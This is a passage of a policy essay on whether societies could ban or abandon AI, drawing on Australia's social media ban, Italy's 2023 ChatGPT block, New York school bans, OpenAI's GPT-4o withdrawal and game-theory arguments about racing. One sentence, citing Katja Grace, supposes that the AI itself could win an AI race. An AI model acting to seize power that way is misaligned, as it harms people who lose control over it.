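| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
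| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat in favour of the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About seven in ten of the children who had accounts before the ban still had one afterwards. About 13% of all the children surveyed no longer had an account, which would be roughly a quarter of a million children nationally. Most of these children still watched without an account, and only 3% of all those surveyed had given up both their accounts and the platforms.

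The survey has no comparison group, so some of the change could have happened without the ban. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the ban may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures show. eSafety enforces the policy it was evaluating, but it had outside academics review the work, and the results were hardly favourable to the policy.

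How the children kept their accounts matters more for the attachment argument than how many kept them. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, the account listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the age check had got their age wrong. Far fewer had made an effort to keep their access. About 11% had help from a parent, 7% used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one.

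That last figure gives a rough measure of how badly children wanted their accounts back. It amounts to about 30 children, and about 155 of those who had accounts before the ban said they had lost at least one. So perhaps one in five of the children who lost an account replaced it within three months. The two groups don't match exactly, and some children had less reason to open a new account because they had another one. But the low rate suggests that many children will not go to much trouble to recover an account, at least while they can watch most of the same videos without one.

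Other children moved to different services. The share who used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from about 17% to 22%, and children reported using messaging services and online games more often. eSafety found little change in offline activities or wellbeing, and 65% of the children thought the ban had made no difference to them. A few said they felt less connected, while others felt less pressure to be online. EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects* cites reports from educators that some pupils seemed relieved.

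One would expect relief if social media is partly a collective trap. A ban is supposed to free people from such a trap by making everyone leave together, but Australia's has not yet done that. A child who loses her TikTok account while seven in ten of the others keep theirs has been made to leave nearly alone, the outcome users like least. Even so, the beliefs in the table moved in the direction the ban's supporters wanted, with fewer children thinking that everyone was on social media or that those who weren't were missing out. If these beliefs continue to weaken, even children who still have accounts will feel less pressure to use them.

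The government has responded to evasion by putting more pressure on the companies. According to Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026), eSafety said on 31 March that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that the government doubled the maximum penalties in June. Parents' support had not fallen by the spring, so the ban has survived poor enforcement so far. But the researchers did not ask the children whether they supported the ban, so the survey did not measure anyone's willingness to give up their own account for good.

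### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, caused the first withdrawal of a popular chatbot from a democratic country. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

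According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, that it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing checked users' ages. A recent data breach had added to the urgency. Engineers and lawyers could deal with most of these complaints. The Garante's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April 2023, set out what it would accept. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish clearer information, let people object to the use of their data, and ask new users to declare their age.

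OpenAI agreed to enough of this for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what a society does when a technology unsettles it, but better evidence of how people react when they suddenly lose access to a chatbot.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how programmers reacted, using public records of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared users in Italy with those in nearby countries before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Anything that affected programmers everywhere, such as a slow week, would show up in both groups, so a change only in Italy probably came from the loss of ChatGPT.

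In April 2023, while the block was still in force, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this result with a very different one.

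| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user released a finished version of some software that day | Whether a user did any of several kinds of productive work that day |
| How they divided users | Those who named a company or other organisation, and those who did not | Those with GitHub accounts from 2017 or later, and those with older ones |
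| Main result | Releases down about 50% for two working days among users who named an organisation | No clear overall change; newer users about 10% more likely to produce something for two working days |

The early result was fragile. On a normal day about 2.4% of these users released anything, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points, or half. The sample had about 960 such users in Italy, so this meant some 23 fewer releases over two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear fall in broader measures of those users' work, and none at all among users who had not named an organisation.

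The revised study deserves more trust because it has more users and a measure that depends less on rare events. It found that less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on answers they could not tell were faulty, or that the chatbot had distracted them. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer reported problems, a more routine task that ChatGPT may have helped them with.

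*Beyond Code* (2025), by another group of researchers, reports that Italian productivity fell 8.7% just after the block. Because careful researchers have found a large drop, a small drop and no drop in the same event, the effect was probably not large. Italian programmers also had substitutes, since the block did not cover rival chatbots or GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

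The evidence on evasion was the same in both versions. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than searches in other European countries would have predicted. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher that week. These figures show that many people looked for a way round the block within one working day, but nobody has daily figures for VPN use, so we don't know how many succeeded.

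ChatGPT was four months old at the time, but one Italian developer whom Kreitmeir and Raschky quote already called it "an essential part" of the daily routine. If he was typical, people form a habit of using AI within months, much faster than a canton comes to depend on cars. But the output data suggest that he and his colleagues could manage without it better than they thought. This is a reason to distrust complaints made in the first days of a ban, when people feel the loss but haven't yet found substitutes.

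The Garante issued a further order against OpenAI in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, without ruling on the alleged violations, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's article *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

### New York's schools change their minds twice

New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in the first week of January 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot's release. Officials said they were worried about harm to pupils' learning and about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's responses. They added that quick answers do not build critical thinking. Schools could still ask for access, and pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones or at home.

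The schools' ban on the chatbot lasted about four months. In May 2023 the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their lives and work. He mainly argued that AI was coming whatever the schools did. He did not claim that the chatbot had become more accurate or that pupils had stopped copying from it.

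A later chancellor, Kamar Samuels, took the opposite view. He and the mayor imposed the one-year moratorium that keeps most AI from pupils until high school. The city was again worried about safety and children's thinking, and it now also wanted human instruction for its own sake.

New York City gave up a narrow ban in 2023 and adopted a broader one in 2026, although American teenagers used AI far more by then. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that the share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. If attachment worked as the argument predicts, the first ban should have been easy and the second impossible. The two bans therefore count against the third premise, that people will have built AI into their practices before it unsettles them enough to want a ban. In New York, some unease came before dependence, and more came after several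 years of use.

The comparison is limited because the later ban exempts high schools and covers younger children, who had the least to give up. It also covers new pupils every year. A seven-year-old in 2026 has no more experience of writing with a chatbot than a seven-year-old had in 2022, so a school can return to a ban long after adults would find one hard to accept.

### When makers withdraw a model

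OpenAI has shown more clearly than any government how some users feel about losing a chatbot. On 7 August 2025 it released a new model, GPT-5, and removed the older ones from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which had been the standard model for more than a year. Users protested at once, many of them on Reddit. Some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded. Others said they had lost a friend or a source of comfort, and found GPT-5 cold.

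Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so. The removal had affected everyone who used ChatGPT, about 700 million people a week at the time, but nobody knows how many of them minded. The protesters succeeded partly because giving in was easy for OpenAI, which still had the model and only had to put it back on a menu.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users petitioned and protested again, but this time the company went ahead. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.1% would be some 800,000 people. That percentage also included people who did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. Among subscribers who could, the share may have been closer to 2%.

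These users are good evidence for the second premise of the attachment argument, that people value their present practices above equally good alternatives. GPT-5 was better by most technical measures and was available in the same place at the same price, but they still wanted GPT-4o. For companionship, the premise seems to hold strongly for a minority of users. But nearly everyone else moved to the newer models within six months, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because so few people were left to object.

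Anthropic, a rival company, launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended it for about 18 days before restoring it. The suspension is weak evidence about attachment to Fable 5 itself, because the model was too new for anyone to have spent years with it, and users who needed a chatbot in the meantime could use another company's.

The people who protested to get GPT-4o back wanted one particular model. Many of them would have said that OpenAI had already taken away what they cared about, even though it left them plenty of other AI, so their protests don't show that the public would never give up AI. Someone attached to one model would object to a routine software update that replaced it, but may be indifferent to the other models. Someone who relies on AI to answer her emails may not care which model does it, and would object only to a general ban.

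Nobody has yet observed how the second person would react, because no democratic country has withdrawn all chatbots at once. Italy blocked one but left its rivals running. Makers also replace their models so often that users may not become very attached to any single one, even as they grow steadily more used to having some AI available. If so, a government would find it easier to ban one disturbing model but harder to ban the whole category.

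### What people use and what they say they want

OpenAI reported that 1.2 billion people a week were using its products in September 2026, though a weekly user may ask for only one recipe. AI seems less widespread in the US Census Bureau's July survey, which found 22% of American firms using it. But most firms are small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher than 22%.

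In June 2025 Pew asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10% were more excited. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build more powerful AI, reported in October 2025 that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable.

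These polls are at least a year old, and opinion may have changed since. They also measured different things. Pew measured how people feel about AI, and a person can worry about AI in general while liking the program that translates her letters. Gallup and the institute asked about development, and someone who wants companies to stop building more powerful systems is not asking them to remove existing ones. Pollsters could test attachment by asking people whether they would accept losing the chatbot they used that morning, and whether their answer would change if everyone else lost theirs too.

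Pew has asked its question repeatedly. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%. Concern barely moved while use almost doubled, which suggests that using AI doesn't quickly make people comfortable with it.

The worried people and the new users may be different people, and two years is a short time. But the numbers do not support the expectation that everyone will be at ease with AI before anyone thinks of banning it. For now, a large part of the American public uses AI and is uneasy about it, much as Australian parents worried about social media while their children were on it. The ban those parents supported applied to their children's accounts and did not require them to close their own.

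## Whether one society can ban AI while others keep it

A country could be willing to live without AI and still keep it because it feared the countries that would not give it up. This competition argument does not depend on anyone being attached to AI. The weavers of Hamburg had no fondness for the ribbon loom, but they could not stop merchants in Basel from using it. A country with no rivals might still keep AI because its people liked it too much to give it up.

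The two obstacles, fear of falling behind other countries and attachment to AI, call for different remedies. A treaty that bound every country would end the fear, but people would miss their chatbots just as much. The obstacles also affect different uses of AI. A ban on AI companions would take a great deal from someone who talks to a chatbot every night, but it would hardly weaken the country's army or its exports. A general may have no attachment to the software that plans his supplies and still refuse to give it up while an enemy has it.

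The competition argument assumes that:

1. AI gives a society that uses it a large economic or military advantage over one that does not.
2. No substitute gives the same advantage.
3. At least one rival will go on using and improving AI.
4. The rivals cannot reach an agreement that each trusts the others to keep.
5. No society will put up with the disadvantage for long.

If all five are true, a society will either never ban AI alone or soon repeal the ban. The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok faced a similar problem, since each would lose out by leaving alone. A government could solve their problem by closing everyone's account, but no government has authority over both the United States and China.

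### Vinge and Mechanize

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence. He thought work on it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

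Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He also doubted that a ban on AI projects would be broad enough. Computer networks and closer links between people and computers might also lead to superhuman intelligence, and people were constantly improving these without thinking of it as AI research.

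Vinge relied more on reasoning than on historical cases. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) provide some cases in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that any barriers people put in its way only delay it.

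Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible. Some of their evidence comes from people and societies that developed the same things independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. By the time Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army without any contact with Europe.

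Several governments have tried to control a technology and failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

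Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that this was possible because nuclear power had good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. What happened when Germany and Italy closed their reactors fits the first reason. Their claim is therefore narrower than the comparison with a stream suggests. They expect control to fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they think AI does.

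### How far the history supports them

Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor rarely keeps an invention out of the world. In 1886, for example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently invented the same process for making aluminium. But nobody in either country was trying to do without aluminium, so the example doesn't show whether a society can stop using something.

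The failed attempts at control were not internal bans on use either. Britain wanted the machines for itself and tried to keep them from foreigners. The Catholic monarchs wanted presses that printed approved books. The American rules on encryption mainly restricted exports. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, and the evidence from them is mixed. The great powers have kept theirs, but Maas found that most of the states that considered or started weapons programmes dropped them, even though some of their rivals had the bomb. Toyama calls it an impressive feat that only eight or nine countries have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first bomb. South Africa gave up weapons it already had, dismantling the several bombs it had built.

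Basel's ribbons and the foreign rifles that alarmed the shogunate support the competition argument better than most of Mechanize's examples. In both cases, authorities controlled a technology among their own subjects until foreigners got ahead by using it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago (2025) disputes that societies always adopt the best method available. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport, although the Maya built a straight road more than sixty miles long. The Incas had llamas carry goods on their backs instead of pulling carts. Drago also objects that Mechanize's claim can't be refuted, because a technology counts as decisive if people develop it and as not decisive if they hold back. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as they have done with AI.

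Drago wants to steer AI towards systems that help people work instead of replacing them, and he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that is building such systems. He takes renewable energy as his example, which governments subsidised while it cost more than coal and which can now compete on price. Drago doesn't defend a ban, but if he is right, a country could develop a substitute before banning anything. It might give up general AI that replaces workers but keep narrow tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, and so lose much less to its rivals.

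Solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant, but a worker with an AI assistant may be slower than a rival's fully automated office. Drago expects assisted workers to stay competitive for a long time, though he says that he cannot guarantee this and that Mechanize cannot guarantee the opposite.

### Joy's relinquishment

In an essay for Wired (2000), Bill Joy proposed limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment, and had in mind robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. Much of this did not yet exist, so relinquishing it would mostly have meant not developing it.

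His example was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would sooner or later have armed terrorists and hostile states. A lead is worth little if everyone else can soon copy it. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

The Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty, much as Vinge would have expected. The United States did not resume its own programme, yet it seems to have lost little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country can therefore give up a weapon that others keep when the weapon adds little to its security. Giving up AI while others keep it would be much riskier if AI is as useful as Mechanize believes.

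Joy knew that his proposal would be harder to carry out than nuclear arms control. Military and civilian nuclear work were fairly easy to tell apart, and anyone with the right instruments could detect a test, but the new technologies were commercial from the start. He wrote that people were developing them because of their habits, desires, economic system and "competitive need to know", not because an enemy was forcing them to. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

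Maas, who collected some 160 possible cases of restraint, is more hopeful than Kurzweil but admits that AI is a hard case. In the past, states were more likely to hold back on their own when a technology needed years of work with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all, and that it lacks many of the features that helped states agree to ban weapons. AI companies earn money from each version while they build the next, and several are competing. Public dislike may be the exception, since many Americans tell pollsters they are uneasy about AI.

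### When it pays to race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether AI is an arms race. She compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build something. A player who builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", both players lose ten units if either builds. The third game has a 50% chance of playing out like the suicide race and a 50% chance of playing out like the ordinary arms race.

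| What happens | Your result in an arms race | If building destroys everything | If the chance of destruction is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building regardless of what its rival does. Building scores 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. If building is certain to destroy everything, a player does better by never building, even if its rival does. If the chance of destruction is 50%, a player does best by matching its rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold back without either being tempted to cheat.

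With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace says that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which would make this an arms race. But she stresses that the payoffs are made up, and extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If destruction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, which is within the researchers' 5–10% range.

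Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival cares only about speed, but your best strategy is still to put all your effort into safety, because the rival will probably win and half of the benefit of your safety work goes to them. Grace (2023) adds in a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

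Her reply helps a society much less if it finds AI unsettling but not deadly. Suppose AI doesn't destroy anything, but it disturbs life in any country that builds it and so lowers that country's payoff by five units. A country that builds alone now gets 4, and if both build, each gets −6. Each still does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −6, though both would get 0 if neither built. They need an agreement not to build, and each has a reason to break it. A country would give AI up alone only if the disturbance lowered its payoff by more than nine units.

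The ten units stand for what a society loses when a rival gets ahead. A community inside a larger country may lose less, which may be why so many lasting bans come from such communities. An Amish church loses some business to competitors, but the United States defends its members whatever technology they use. Graubünden could ban cars while the Swiss army still drove on its roads. A nation has nobody to compete on its behalf, so it could lose far more.

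Grace also thinks countries can restrain themselves without a treaty. Hardly anyone edits human embryos to produce children, although a country might gain by it. The Chinese scientist who did so went to prison in China. Governments with different values adopted similar rules because they had similar worries. The same could happen with AI, but genetic changes to children would take decades to benefit a country, while better software can be useful on the day of its release.

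### Policing a ban

Even a country that accepted the disadvantage would have to enforce its ban, and a lasting ban would need enforcement abroad too. Research could move to countries that allowed it, and better methods might eventually let people build powerful AI on a home computer. Barnett has written that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state". Others fear that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny.

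Joy foresaw that inspectors would have to check companies as well as laboratories "on an unprecedented scale", which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He hoped that new intellectual property protections would make companies willing to admit inspectors, and that scientists would report colleagues who broke the rules. The Register found the inspections impractical but the idea about intellectual property interesting.

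AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* answers that ordinary regulation has held back whole industries without a police state. From the late 1970s, American rules made nuclear reactors so expensive that companies started almost no new ones. Training the most capable AI takes large data centres and chips that only a few firms can make, so inspectors would know where to look. Better methods would also arrive more slowly if money and talented people left the field. Barnett himself thinks ordinary institutions might sustain a 50-year pause, twice as long as Graubünden's car ban, but not a 1,000-year one.

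These answers work better for stopping the next model than for removing existing ones. Anyone can download a fairly capable model and run it at home. Toyama points out that software is hard to recall, citing hacking tools that the US National Security Agency developed and China, Russia and North Korea later used. A government could order companies to close their chatbots to the public, as Italy did with ChatGPT for a month. To find people who kept using AI in private, it would have to search their computers or ask their neighbours to inform on them, as the Satmar rebbe asked his followers to do.

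How many violations a ban can tolerate depends on its purpose. If a single hidden laboratory could cause a catastrophe, even a few violations would be too many. But if a country wants its schools, offices and friendships to work without AI, it can tolerate much more cheating. Some Haredim, for example, keep forbidden smartphones without making smartphones normal in their neighbourhoods. A country that bans AI because it is unsettling therefore needs less policing than one that bans it because it is deadly, but it also has a weaker case for any searches it carries out.

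### The pauses of 2026

The competition argument had a partial test among the leading AI companies in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company made this change because of what other companies might do, not because of attachment.

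The company's later behaviour fits the same pattern. In July a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for a coordinated slowdown. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. A company that lets evaluators in keeps most of its lead, but one that slows down could lose it, and Amodei proposed that companies slow down together.

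OpenAI did stop some work alone. In August, after a security incident involving its own systems, it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training and some other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

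Vinge's argument does not predict that a leading company will stop while its rivals continue. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another incident could have led to lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost customers. In Grace's terms, the danger fell on the builder, and avoiding such a danger is not much of a sacrifice. The August pause was also short. A year-long pause in which competitors overtook OpenAI would have been much stronger evidence against the competition argument.

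The training pauses were moratoria on development. OpenAI built the shelved model but never released it to the public, much as Austria built its reactor at Zwentendorf but never used it. None of these events took away a technology that people outside the company were already using, so they provide no evidence about attachment. They do show that a company can stop quickly when its managers want to, which had been in some doubt.

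### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has sided with the competition argument. In September, CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet on 25 September, after he met Xi Jinping at the White House, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November.

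*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost the same except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese write "AI". The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

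These terms do not limit what either country may build or use, so the agreement is neither a moratorium nor a ban. But it is relevant to whether rivals can ever trust each other to keep an agreement. Two governments that wanted to limit AI would first need to agree on how to test a model and whom to call when something went wrong, and the two countries are now discussing both. Even if they agree, they could keep racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for years after setting up their hotline in 1963.

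The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in *Is AI dominance inevitable?*, rejects most claims that AI is inevitable but grants that the argument from national security has "real purchase". He objects to accepting it completely, because a government that does will stop looking for agreements with its adversaries. Grace argued similarly in 2022 that if the United States would slow down but for China, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. As far as the published terms show, neither country has yet made such an offer.

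### Data centres and police cameras

Local governments have acted with less regard for rivals. Some have declared moratoria on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and a pause in Texas followed in August 2026. Residents usually object to the noise and to the demand for land, water and electricity. Such a moratorium is non-development, because it stops a building before anyone has used it. People in the town can still use chatbots that run in data centres in other states.

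The pauses in Texas and elsewhere are too recent to show whether they will last, but Singapore's has ended. The country stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter rules on efficiency. In the meantime, many operators built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. As the German guilds had found with Basel, a ban can move an industry to a neighbour. That is a success if the aim is to protect the local water supply, but a ban meant to slow AI works only when most of the neighbours do the same.

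City bans on police use of facial recognition are internal bans, and they have lasted better than one might expect. In 2019, Oakland became the third American city to adopt one, after San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts.

| Place | Ban began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Oakland | 2019 | Still in force five years later |
| Boston | 2020 | Still in force four years later |
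| California, police body cameras only | 2020 | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Council allowed searches for violent crimes in 2022 |
| Virginia, local police | 2021 | Legislature allowed limited use in 2022 |

Not all of these bans took away a tool the police were using. Boston's police said they were not using the technology when the city banned it, so they lost only the option of using it. New Orleans police had been getting searches done through other agencies, and the city council partly lifted its ban within two years, when violent crime was rising. Voters and police who wanted crimes solved pushed for the change, though no rival city had gained an advantage.

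Cities that kept their bans on police use of facial recognition also had outside help. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in two of them, San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police said their handful of requests produced no matches, while officers in Austin received results from at least 13 searches.
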